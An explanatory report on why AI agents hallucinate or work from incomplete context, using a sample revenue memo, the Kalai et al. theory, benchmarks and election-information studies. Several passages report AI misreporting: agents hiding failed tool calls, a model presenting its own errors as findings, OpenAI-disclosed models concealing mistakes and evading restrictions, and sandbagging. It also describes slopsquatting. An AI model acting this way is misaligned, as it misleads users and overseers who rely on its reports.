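# Hallucination and missing context in AI agents, and the cost of checking their work

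## How an AI agent works and why someone has to check it

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task by running a language model in a loop. The model calls tools, such as a web search, a file system or a code interpreter, processes the results, and continues until it judges the task finished. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide for engineers from Anthropic, maker of the Claude models, defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop" (an LLM is a large language model). People use agents for work such as programming, research and drafting documents.

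Agents make two kinds of error that are hard to spot in finished work. They state things that are false (researchers call this hallucination), and they reason correctly from information that is incomplete, outdated or wrong for the task. The output rarely shows which parts are affected, so someone has to check it, which takes time and skill. If checking takes as long as doing the work, there is little point in giving it to an agent.

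### Agents at the end of 2026

Large companies are scaling up agents faster than smaller ones. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) reports McKinsey's annual survey, in which 40% of respondents at organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue said their organisation was scaling up agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share at smaller organisations stayed at 22%. The most common areas for agents were IT, knowledge management and software engineering. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) points out that these figures come from 1,719 people describing their own employers, so they are not a count of firms.

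The systems are capable. OpenAI offers its GPT-6 Astra model for filling in online forms, updating customer records, organising calendars, researching online and drafting summaries. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of how well a model operates a computer, Astra scores 72.6%, taking roughly 40 minutes per task. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a task's difficulty by how long a human expert needs to do it. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task, by this measure, at which it succeeds about half the time (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Early in 2026, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours of expert work, with an error range from 5 to 66 hours.

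That number is already out of date. In November, METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Progress is less even on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR also had models design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

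### Predicting text piece by piece

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Developers train it on a vast amount of writing, then train it further to follow instructions and answer as an assistant. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. The software picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence, and runs the model again. A page of text takes many hundreds of these rounds.

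Suppose the sequence ends with "Revenue in the third quarter was $". If a spreadsheet with the total appears earlier in the sequence, a good model puts nearly all the probability on the right digits. Without the spreadsheet, the model still computes a probability for every possible next token. It may have learned to stop and write that the figure is missing. If it hasn't, it produces digits that look exactly like ones copied from a file.

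So a model's output can draw only on the patterns learned in training and the text the model is given at that moment, which is called the context. The context includes the instructions, the conversation so far, and any files and tool results that the software has added. Its size is limited by the context window, the largest number of tokens the model can handle in one run, counting both input and output. For example, a company's unpublished results for last quarter were not in the training data. If they are not in the context either, because they are in an unopened file or only a colleague knows them, they cannot influence what the model writes.

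### The agent loop

A model on its own produces only text. A surrounding program, which engineers call a harness, turns some of that text into actions. The clearest public account is by Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, which describes Codex, OpenAI's software agent. A task runs like this:

1. The harness puts together a prompt. Besides the user's request it holds standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the agent's permissions, and details such as the folder in which the agent is working.
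2. The model reads the prompt and produces either a message for the user or a tool call. A tool call is a short piece of structured text that names a tool and what to do with it, for instance a command to list the files in a folder.
3. If it is a tool call, the harness carries it out and adds the result to the end of the prompt.
4. The harness runs the model again on the longer prompt. The model can now use the result to revise its plan, open another file or correct a command that failed.
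5. This repeats until the model produces a message for the user instead of a tool call. The turn is then over.

The model has no memory between these runs apart from the prompt, so Codex sends the entire history again each time, and the history grows with every step. A single turn can include hundreds of tool calls, enough to fill the context window. When the history passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, a process called compaction. This lets an agent work for hours, but Anthropic warns that aggressive compaction can drop details whose importance only becomes clear later.

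Agents also limit what they read in the first place. Instead of loading a whole drive into the context, an agent can keep a list of file paths and open files as it needs them, using folder names, file names and dates to judge which ones matter. This works well if the drive is tidy, but the agent can easily open the wrong file if it isn't.

The loop ends, and the task counts as finished, when the model writes a closing message. A typical one, from Bolin, is "I added the architecture.md you asked for". Nothing in the basic loop compares that message with what happened. Developers can add checks, and software often has tests to run, but most documents have no equivalent.

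### A memo with three errors

Suppose a manager asks an agent for a one-page memo on third-quarter revenue, using files on the company's shared drive. The agent lists the folders, opens several spreadsheets and slide decks, does some arithmetic, writes the memo and reports that it is ready. Most of the memo is right, but three things are wrong with it.

- **Error A, the invented figure.** The memo puts revenue from the company's largest customer at $6.2 million. No file on the drive contains that number or anything from which the agent could have worked it out.
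- **Error B, the superseded total.** The memo gives total revenue as $41.5 million. The agent copied this correctly from a spreadsheet, but the spreadsheet is a forecast from July. The finance team has since replaced it with the actual result, $38.9 million, which sits in another folder.
- **Error C, the missing refund.** In September the company agreed to refund a customer $2 million. The only record is an email, the accounts do not yet reflect it, and the memo does not mention it.

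The invented figure is a hallucination. The other two errors come from incomplete context. The agent made reasonable use of the files it opened, but they were the wrong files or too few. The missing refund is also an omission, so the memo has no sentence about it for a reader to doubt.

All three read equally well. The invented $6.2 million is stated as confidently as the correct figures. A human analyst who lacked the customer's figure would probably have asked someone or left a gap that a reader would notice. The forecast total is worse in one respect, because a manager who checks it against the July spreadsheet will find the same number.

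In *Beyond Fluency*, Sinha, Das and colleagues (2026) use the term "fluency trap" for this problem, in which an agent's language stays coherent whether or not its work is sound. They describe agents that, instead of reporting a failed tool call, produce a plausible account that hides the failure. The invented figure in the memo could have arisen this way if a spreadsheet of customer accounts had failed to open. *Beyond Fluency* is a position paper by engineers at Google and contains no new measurements, so it is evidence that practitioners run into the problem, but not of how often they do.

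### What reaches the user

When the agent stops, the manager has a closing message and a memo. The agent may have made dozens of tool calls to produce them, and the record of those calls shows which folders it listed, which files it opened or skipped, and which commands failed. Even when the software lets the manager see this record, reading all of it is slow, and the manager used an agent to avoid slow work.

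In larger systems, more steps separate the user from the evidence. One agent may split a task among several sub-agents, each with its own context window. According to Anthropic, a sub-agent may use tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of 1,000 to 2,000. The lead agent then writes its report from the summaries. If a sub-agent read in the July spreadsheet that the numbers were provisional but left this out of its summary, the lead agent can find this only by opening the spreadsheet itself.

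An agent's report can mislead a reader who has no other information about the work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave leading models tasks from the daily work of their employer, the research group Epoch AI. One task was to run a small pilot experiment on other AI models. GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the length of their output too low, so 22% of the runs could not return any answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models can do. The failures were real, but a reader had to know about the limit to see that the interpretation was wrong.

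### Why the checking falls to the user

Someone who delegates a task hands over the work but remains answerable for the result. The manager will send the memo under their own name. If the finance director bases spending plans on having $41.5 million and the money is not there, the director will ask the manager to explain. "The agent wrote it" explains how the error happened, but the manager is still responsible, because no one can hold the agent to account. It has no job or reputation to lose and cannot make good a loss.

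Asking the agent where a figure came from is often worthwhile, but the answer comes from the same model, working from the same context or a compacted version of it. If the refund email was never in the agent's context, the agent cannot mention it when the manager asks whether anything is missing, unless the question prompts it to search somewhere new.

Organisations seem to act on this. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveyed 1,100 developers and other technology professionals. *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key* (Salivio, 2026) reports that use of agents at work had risen sharply over the year, while most organisations still limited what agents may do on their own. 82% of respondents were worried about the accuracy and security of agents.

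Better models have already made this checking unnecessary for some tasks. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from their evaluation because Claude Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt most of the time, and Epoch now partly automates that step. On the remaining tasks, someone still had to find and fix each mistake. The best models met 65% of the standards that Epoch would apply to an employee's work, which Hong and colleagues count as failure because Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece if a person had submitted it.

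The best evidence on the other side comes from *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), in which Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, tries out a newer model and argues that its weaknesses are no longer simple errors or hallucinations. He asked Claude Fable 5.2 to recreate a famously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. It built a website covering 35 major works, which Mollick thinks would have taken people months. The faults were in taste and judgment. The first version was accurate but joyless, and some of the readings of poems ignored what Auden had said about them. The agent fixed each problem in minutes but had noticed none of them itself. Mollick found no major factual errors, but he had to cross-check the site himself and with other AI models before he could say so.

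## Hallucination: false statements presented as fact

The revenue memo's figure of $6.2 million for the largest customer is a hallucination, meaning a false or unsupported statement presented as fact. Most definitions mention only the falsehood. OpenAI's short explainer *Why language models hallucinate* defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". *Lecture 9* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), from the notes of an MIT course, counts any false information that a model outputs.

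For someone who has to check the work, an unsupported statement is as serious as a false one. If the customer's revenue really was $6.2 million, the memo was right by luck, and the next figure the agent produced in the same way would probably be wrong. To count as a hallucination, the statement must also be presented as fact. If the memo had given "roughly $6 million, a guess, since I found no customer accounts", the manager would have known what to look up.

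### Conflict with the world and conflict with the source

Researchers call a statement that conflicts with the world a failure of factuality, and one that conflicts with the material the agent was working from a failure of faithfulness. The memo's total revenue of $41.5 million is faithful because it matches the July spreadsheet, but false because the actual result was $38.9 million. If the agent had misread the spreadsheet and happened to write $38.9 million, the total would have been true but unfaithful. The superseded $41.5 million total does not count as a hallucination because it had support in a file.

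An older pair of terms, intrinsic and extrinsic, makes a similar distinction. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) call a hallucination intrinsic if it contradicts the user's prompt. They asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials it answered 2 or 3, although the word in the prompt has only one. An extrinsic hallucination contradicts the training data or the outside world, as an invented birthday does.

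Developers use their own categories of hallucination. *Honesty & Hallucinations* summarises Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the document in which Anthropic reports its tests of the model. Anthropic tests factual hallucinations separately from input hallucinations, which concern the material available to the model.

The distinction affects how much work it takes to check a statement. A reader can catch an unfaithful statement by comparing it with the file, but catching a statement that is false about the world requires outside knowledge, which the reader may have to look up.

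### What an agent can invent

A chatbot hallucinates in its answer, but an agent can also hallucinate in the steps before it. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) sorts these cases by stage. In planning, the agent makes up a premise. In tool use, it makes up a tool or a parameter, or passes an input that doesn't fit the task. In perception, it calls the right tool and then distorts or leaves out part of the result.

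*Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark of tasks in business software, has finer labels. Applied to the revenue memo, they would cover cases like these:

| What the agent invents | Example | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A value | It gives the customer an account number that no file contains | Parameter hallucination |
| An action | It claims to have compared the total with the ledger, but the record shows no such step | Action hallucination |
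| A state of affairs | It mentions a backup copy of the memo that does not exist | State hallucination |
| A success | It reports the memo as saved after the save command failed | Outcome hallucination |
| A capability | It calls an export function that the finance software lacks | Capability hallucination |

Invented actions and successes damage trust the most, because the closing message is often the first thing a user reads and sometimes the only thing. They are also among the easiest hallucinations to check automatically. The record shows whether the agent opened the ledger, and *Agent-Diff* grades agents on what changed in the software, so an agent gets no credit for falsely reporting success.

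Finding where an error began is harder, because an agent can invent an account number early on and then use it consistently in dozens of later steps. *AgentHallu* (2026) collects 693 records of agents' work, in which people marked whether the agent hallucinated, at which step it first did so, and why. Thirteen leading models had considerable trouble locating that step.

Attackers can exploit one kind of hallucination in programming agents. Most software relies on packages, ready-made pieces of code that programmers download by name from public registries. A model writing code sometimes names a package that does not exist, usually a believable blend of real names. This is harmless while the name is unclaimed, because the installation fails and the programmer sees an error. But registries generally let anyone claim an unused name. An attacker can ask popular models common programming questions,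 note which invented names keep coming up, and publish malicious code under those names, so that the installation succeeds. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

Agents increase the risk from invented package names because an agent may run the install command itself, with access to a company's code and passwords. If someone has registered the invented name, the install won't produce the error message that would have exposed it. Before approving an unfamiliar package, a user has to check who published it and when, since a package can exist without being safe.

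### Errors that look the same to the user

Other faults produce false sentences too, and a user who sees only the finished work often can't tell which one is responsible.

An ordinary slip happens when the agent has the right material and a sound method but makes a mistake in applying it, such as leaving the last row out of a sum. Anyone who retraces the work will find the mistake, but the invented $6.2 million has no work behind it to retrace. Researchers don't always make this distinction. Kalai and colleagues classify the miscounted Ds as a hallucination, though the error looks more like a slip.

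An agent may also state a falsehood because it agrees with a mistaken user, which researchers call sycophancy. For example, the manager might write "revenue was about $45 million, wasn't it?" and the agent might adopt that wrong number. Asking again without the hint may produce a different answer. Anthropic measures hallucination and sycophancy separately, and reports marked improvement on both from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5.

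A false statement is deception only if the model has information that contradicts it or acts to hide something. Colliander (2026), in *Avslöjandet*, reports that OpenAI disclosed six such cases in September. Among other things, models had made up figures, concealed mistakes and written themselves instructions for getting around their restrictions. OpenAI observed all six during training or evaluation.

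AI companies draw the line between hallucination and deception differently. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate sections on hallucinations and on deceiving users, and includes a test with a broken search tool in the latter. Anthropic treats invented tool results as hallucination. So when a model makes up results after a failed search, one company may count it as deception and another as hallucination.

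Finally, an agent may do less than it could without saying so. If it reads ten of forty contracts and reports that the review is complete, the manager gets the same false report whether the agent lost track or held back on purpose. Researchers call deliberate underperformance sandbagging.

The manager has to make the same correction to the memo whatever caused the error, but the cause affects where the next error is likely to be. Hallucinations are most common where evidence is missing. Sycophantic errors match what the user already believes, so a user looking for anything odd will miss them. Deliberate concealment would be most common where the agent's work is hardest to check.

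### From writing text to judging it

The most complete explanation of why models hallucinate is a mathematical one by Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang, all then at OpenAI, and Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech. The preprint appeared in 2025, and Nature published a revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, in 2026.

The first half of their argument concerns pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. They prove that even if every sentence in the training text were true, a model that had learned its probabilities well would still produce some false statements. The proof turns the task of writing text into the task of judging it:

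1. Take all the plausible statements on some subject and divide them into valid ones and errors. "I don't know" counts as valid. For one person's birthday there is one right date and there are 364 wrong ones.
2. Set up a test called "Is it valid?". Half of its examples are valid statements drawn from the same source as the training text, and half are errors picked at random. The task is to tell them apart.
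3. Use the language model to take the test. The model gives every statement a probability. If there are E possible errors, label a statement valid when its probability is above 1/E, and an error otherwise.
4. Consider an error that the model labels valid. It makes up 1/(2E) of the test, because errors fill half the test and there are E of them. But its probability is above 1/E, so the model writes it more than twice as often as it appears in the test.
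5. Now consider the valid statements that the model labels as errors. Each has a probability of at most 1/E, so together they hold very little. If the model's probabilities match the training text overall, it still has to give the low-probability statements as a group their full share. Nearly all of that share then falls on errors.

Adding up both kinds of mistake gives a lower bound on how often the model writes something false:

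error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid statements, so V/E is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, measures poor calibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it labels valid and those statements' share of the training text. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because whenever there is a gap, scaling those probabilities up or down would improve the model's predictions.

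Suppose the model has to state the birthday of someone it has never read about, and writing about such people always gives a date. The model cannot tell the right date from the others, so it gets about half of the test wrong. V is 2, counting the true date and "I don't know", and there are 364 wrong dates, so the bound is 2 × 0.5 − 2/364 − δ, or about 99% minus δ. Similarly, a model that spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates will write a wrong one 364 times out of 365.

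### Facts that appear once

How often a model faces such questions depends on how much its training text left out. A method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates this from the facts that appear exactly once. For example, if a fifth of the birthday mentions in a large sample of text concern people who come up only once, then about a fifth of new mentions will concern people who weren't in the sample.

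Kalai and colleagues derive a second bound from this. For arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern, a well-calibrated pretrained model hallucinates at least about as often as the share of training facts that appear only once. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Correction terms lower the bound by one percentage point with a billion training examples and by 12 with a million, so it is of little use for small collections of facts. The bound can't be raised much, because the same theorem describes a method that hallucinates only slightly more often.

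The bound fits what people see in practice. Models rarely get a country's capital wrong, because capitals appear often in the training data. The paper also cites follow-up experiments by Miao and Kearns that largely confirm the link between hallucination and facts that appear only once.

One-off facts explain errors in references to books and articles less well. Authors, publishers and libraries repeat these references many times, so one-off facts should be rare among them, yet invented references have been one of the best-known kinds of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to a second cause, which is that the model represents the material badly. A neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. The miscounted Ds have a similar explanation, because the model processes "DEEPSEEK" as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K rather than as individual letters.

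### Why grading rewards a guess

Developers train models further after pretraining, partly to remove errors like these, and the second half of the argument explains why confident guesses survive that training. Most tests of language models score each answer as right or wrong, and "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer. Any guess with some chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining. Students guess for the same reason in exams that don't deduct points for mistakes.

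Of the ten influential benchmarks the paper examines, nine give no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth, WildBench, gives a little, but under its instructions "I don't know" may score below a fair answer containing hallucinations.

Ranking models by accuracy alone can favor a model that makes more errors. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined to answer the rest. o4-mini ranks higher by accuracy, though it made nearly four times as many errors.

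Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how an answer will be scored. Each question states a confidence target, t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. With a target of 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 preprint prints 2 here, which is a slip, because its own formula gives 3.)

Take an answer that the model holds with 60% confidence. It has a 0.6 chance of earning 1 point and a 0.4 chance of losing 3, so its expected score is 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6. Abstaining scores 0 and is the better choice. Under ordinary grading the same guess is worth 0.6. The expected scores for two levels of confidence are:

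| Confidence target | Penalty for a wrong answer | Answer held at 60% | Answer held at 90% | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary grading) | 0 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | 0 | 0 |

The right target depends on the use. A made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a made-up weight limit for a lift.

The researchers tested whether scoring affects which fixes developers would adopt by trying a simple fix on four leading models of late 2025. The model answers each SimpleQA question twice, judges whether the two answers agree, and abstains if they don't. With Gemini 3 Pro, this cut wrong answers from 28% to 9%, but correct answers also fell, from 71% to 61%. With GPT-5, wrong answers fell from 44% to 14% and correct ones from 49% to 42%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the fix in both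 cases. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the fix improved all four models' scores at every penalty for wrong answers, including a penalty of zero, where the model was told to choose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

### Whether abstention, better grading or search would solve it

The theory applies only to models whose probabilities match their training text, so it doesn't show that hallucination is unavoidable, although some researchers have concluded that it is. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a database of answers and a calculator never hallucinates if it replies "I don't know" to everything else. Such a program is of little use, however. They also cite theoretical work showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training text must either produce some invalid statements or miss part of the range of valid ones.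 A developer can therefore reduce hallucinations by having the model refuse more often, but how many useful answers are lost depends on how well the model can tell what it has support for. Refusals also leave work for the user. If the memo left the customer's revenue blank, the manager would have to find the number.

The claim that grading is a main reason hallucination persists has weaker support than the mathematics. Developers plausibly optimise for the scores they publish, and the experiment shows that developers who judged by accuracy alone would reject a useful fix. But to show that grading causes the guessing, the study would have had to train two otherwise identical models, one under each kind of scoring, and compare them, which it did not do.

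One result even points the other way. When the question stated a penalty of 3 or 9 points, all four models still guessed so often that their scores were negative, so declining every question would have scored higher. They were given the rule but misestimated their chances of being right. Years of training for accuracy could explain that, but so could an inability to estimate confidence. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on the same work, Vempala says later training destroys calibration. The preprint reproduces OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, in which confidence matches accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and less closely after it. The charts are evidence that something in later training does harm, but they don't show that benchmark grading is the cause.

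Extended reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering, removes some hallucinations. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spells out "DEEPSEEK" letter by letter and reliably finds one D. It can do this because the question contains the answer, but reasoning cannot produce a birthday that the model never saw. The four models in the experiment, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, are all reasoning models, and between 28% and 47% of their answers on SimpleQA were wrong.

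Search supplies missing facts, so it helps where reasoning can't. OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.2, a model from late 2025, found incorrect information in up to 10.9% of responses without web browsing and 5.8% with it. Errors remain because a search can fail or return nothing decisive, and a model that learned to guess will then guess. An agent can also misread what it finds, and search doesn't stop an agent from falsely reporting its own actions.

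### Current rates and why they disagree

The most detailed public figures come from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Its benchmark, introduced in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. When it launched, the best models scored only slightly above zero, meaning they gave barely more right answers than wrong ones (Artificial Analysis, 2025).

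Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the version in use since October 2026, leaves out questions that had become too easy. It has three headline measures. Accuracy is the share of all questions a model answers correctly. The net score adds a point for each right answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer, and ignores refusals. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not get right, which also include those it declined or answered in part.

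Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%, and the highest net score, at 67. The difference between the two means that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, and it declined or was only partly right on the other 9%. Wrong answers therefore make up 12 of the 21 percentage points that it did not get right, a hallucination rate of roughly 57%.

The lowest hallucination rates on the same board are 4%, for two versions of Google's Gemini 4 called Carbon and Argon. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, is third at 8%. On an earlier version of the board, Artificial Analysis listed another tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B, first at 1%. A small model doesn't know most answers, but it can reach such a low rate by declining to answer nearly every time it doesn't know. A low hallucination rate therefore doesn't make a model the best source of facts.

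So the most knowledgeable model can also look like one of the less honest. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Claude Fable 5, an earlier model in the series, came first on factual recall and on the overall index, but 15th on avoiding hallucination. For someone with a question, the share of all answers that are wrong is more useful than the hallucination rate. The hallucination rate is more useful for someone who wants to know what happens when the model lacks the answer, as with the customer's revenue in the memo.

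Both measures improved quickly within a year. On the earlier, easier set of questions, Fable 5.1 got 67% right and about 24% wrong. Fable 5.2 halved the wrong answers on the harder set.

The net score also rewards guessing whenever the model is more than 50% sure, because a wrong answer loses only 1 point. In work that calls for 90% confidence, a wrong answer should lose 9 points. Fable 5.2's result would then be 79 − 9 × 12 = −29, below that of a model that declined every question. Fable 5.2 might decline more often if the questions stated the penalty.

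Developers' own tests measure other things. OpenAI measures GPT-6 Astra's hallucinations in conversations that users had flagged. Something had probably already gone wrong in these, so the rate will not match the rate in everyday use. Anthropic tests whether a model describes its own programming work honestly. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) reports from Anthropic's system card that 4.6% of Fable 5's summaries were dishonest, compared with 65.2% of Sonnet 4.6's. A model could score well on this test and badly on AA-Omniscience, which tests what a model remembers rather than how it describes what it did.

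| Measure | What it counts | Out of | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience, wrong answers | Wrong answers | All questions | Fable 5.2: about 12% |
| AA-Omniscience, hallucination rate | Wrong answers | Questions not answered correctly | Fable 5.2: about 57%; Gemini 4 Carbon: 4% |
| Anthropic, code summaries | Dishonest accounts of the model's own work | Summaries of programming work | Fable 5: 4.6% |

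A test of legal work comes closer than these rates to measuring how often an agent with a folder of files will put false statements into a memo. Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers, created the benchmark, and Artificial Analysis runs a version of it with 120 private tasks from 24 areas of practice. Since version 1.1, graders have compared each finished document with the task's source files. A document that contains a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement.

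## Incomplete context: sound reasoning from the wrong information

A grader who compared the revenue memo with the files the agent had opened would catch the invented $6.2 million, but would pass the superseded $41.5 million total and have no reason to think of the missing refund. The total and the refund are both incomplete-context errors. The agent's reasoning was sound, but a fact the task depended on was absent, outdated or not used.

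### Telling it apart from hallucination

Suppose that everything the agent had in view was complete and current. Would the output then be right? If so, the error comes from incomplete context. If the output would still be wrong or unsupported, the cause lies elsewhere, in an invention or a slip. The memo's errors come out like this:

- **Error A, the invented figure.** Even if the opened files held everything there was to know, nothing in them gives $6.2 million. This is a hallucination.
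- **Error B, the superseded total.** If the July spreadsheet were still current, $41.5 million would be right. This is an incomplete-context error.
- **Error C, the missing refund.** If the files recorded every refund, there would be no refund to mention, and the memo would be right to leave it out. This is also an incomplete-context error.

This test is different from asking whether the agent would have got the memo right with the missing files. That question doesn't separate the errors. If the agent had seen the customer's accounts, it would probably have copied the correct figure, so all three errors would look like missing context.

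Error A may well have begun with a gap, such as a spreadsheet that failed to open, which the model filled by inventing a figure. Sinha and colleagues attribute this behaviour to training that rewards models for being helpful and conversational. The result still counts as a hallucination under the test, because the agent had an error message in view and no figure. Fixing the file or training the model to report the failure could prevent this mixed case. Only better information would have prevented the missing refund, because the agent had no failure to report.

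Research on question answering makes a related distinction. *Sufficient Context* (2024) defines context as sufficient when it and the question together are enough for an answer. *Knowing What's Missing* (2025) uses this idea to distinguish cases where the model failed to use its context from cases where the context was insufficient. Either can produce an incomplete-context error. If the agent overlooked a fact in its context, the sufficiency test has to be applied only to the part of the context it used.

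### Facts that nobody wrote down

Some facts are never written down and exist only in people's memories. *The hidden work of making AI usable*, by Glean, gives the example of an agent that can read a process document but has no way to learn about the workaround the team really uses. Glean, which sells workplace AI, surveyed 6,000 people who work mainly on computers, and they reported spending 2.3 hours a week supplying context. The survey suggests such gaps are common but doesn't measure the errors they cause.

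Researchers simulate an unrecorded fact by removing a necessary detail from a question. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) compares leading models on solvable questions and on questions that lack a needed detail. The models did well on the solvable questions but abstained on only 18.6% to 41.4% of the others, depending on the model.

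The same paper found that a model may recognise that a question lacks information and still give a definite answer. Its researchers trained two open models with ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards good responses. This narrowed the gap between recognising that information is missing and declining to answer, but did not close it.

A question with a detail removed might also be odd or difficult in other ways. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) controls for this by taking solvable language puzzles and deleting one example from each to make an unanswerable version. Any difference in how a model responds to the two versions must then come from the deletion.

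These tests are easier than the revenue memo in one respect, since a careful solver can notice that a puzzle lacks a necessary number. The accounts in the memo's folder add up without the refund, so an agent could abstain correctly on every puzzle and still leave the refund out of the memo.

### Facts the agent could not reach or did not look up

The refund is recorded in an email. The agent may have lacked permission to read the mailbox, or it may have had permission but never searched it.

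Many systems supply facts by retrieval: software searches a collection of documents and puts the best-matching passages into the context. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested what small open models do when retrieval goes wrong. Each of 1,000 questions came with five passages, in four versions:

| Version | What the passages contained | Right response |
|---|---|---|
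| Supportive | The answer | Answer |
| Degraded | The answer in three passages, and two on-topic passages without it | Answer |
| Missing | No answer | Abstain |
| Misleading | One passage with a plausible wrong answer in place of the right one, and four without an answer | Abstain |

Telling the models to abstain when the evidence was inadequate worked well when the evidence lacked the answer and poorly when the evidence was misleading. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) reports a similar result. The failure is understandable, since a model that reads one clear, relevant passage with a wrong date can object only if it learned the right date in training. An agent with an outdated spreadsheet is in much the same position, except that the spreadsheet may carry a date or the word "forecast" that could reveal the problem.

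Most of these tests score a single answer per question, but files usually cover only part of a task. The memo's files appeared to cover total revenue but not the largest customer's share. An agent that refused to write the memo because one figure was missing would also have failed. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* studies partly covered questions like this, where the model should answer some parts and decline others.

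Sometimes the agent could look up a fact but doesn't. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), a study for the nonprofit Institute for Strategic Dialogue, tested six AI models on American election rules. All six had web search. Responses that cited no source, probably because the model had not searched, were complete only a third of the time, compared with 71% of all responses in English and 55% in Spanish.

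### Stale answers about voting

Election rules change between elections and old versions stay online, so they are a good test of outdated information. Before the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven AI services: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Perplexity, and Google's Gemini, AI Overviews and AI Mode. The researchers took their questions word for word from Google's most common search suggestions.

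Gardner (2026) reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that 13.9% of answers about voting logistics in the October sample were outdated or inaccurate. Fewer than half of these, 5.9% of all the answers, could have misled a voter into missing a deadline, going on the wrong day or skipping a required step. About a third of Claude's answers to these questions were wrong or out of date, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's.

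The companies responded when McQue (2026) covered the test for the broadcaster NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarises their replies. Anthropic said the researchers had done part of the work through its API, the interface for developers, so some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit answered that it had checked Claude's API responses against its web responses internally and found them comparable. Microsoft said it had improved how Copilot responds to election questions.

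Anthropic's objection is also about context. A consumer app adds standing instructions to each conversation, and a request through the API may arrive without them. If those instructions direct the model to an official source, the same model could do better in the app. The nonprofit's comparison counts against this explanation, but it is weaker evidence because it is unpublished. *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (Anthropic, 2026) gives some indication of how many people such errors reach. It reports that conversations about elections or voting made up 0.51% of US use of Anthropic's consumer app in one recent week.

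The 13.9% combines outdated answers with answers that were wrong for other reasons, so it doesn't show how many errors came from outdated information. De la Fuente and colleagues counted the two separately. In June 2026 they asked their six models 15 ordinary voter questions for each of ten states, in English and Spanish, and compared the responses with answers they had checked against official sources. In English, 16% of responses were incomplete or unclear, 6% were outdated and 6% were inaccurate in some other way, which includes invented requirements and deadlines. Incomplete or unclear responses, which include omissions like the missing refund, were therefore more common than outdated and inaccurate ones together.

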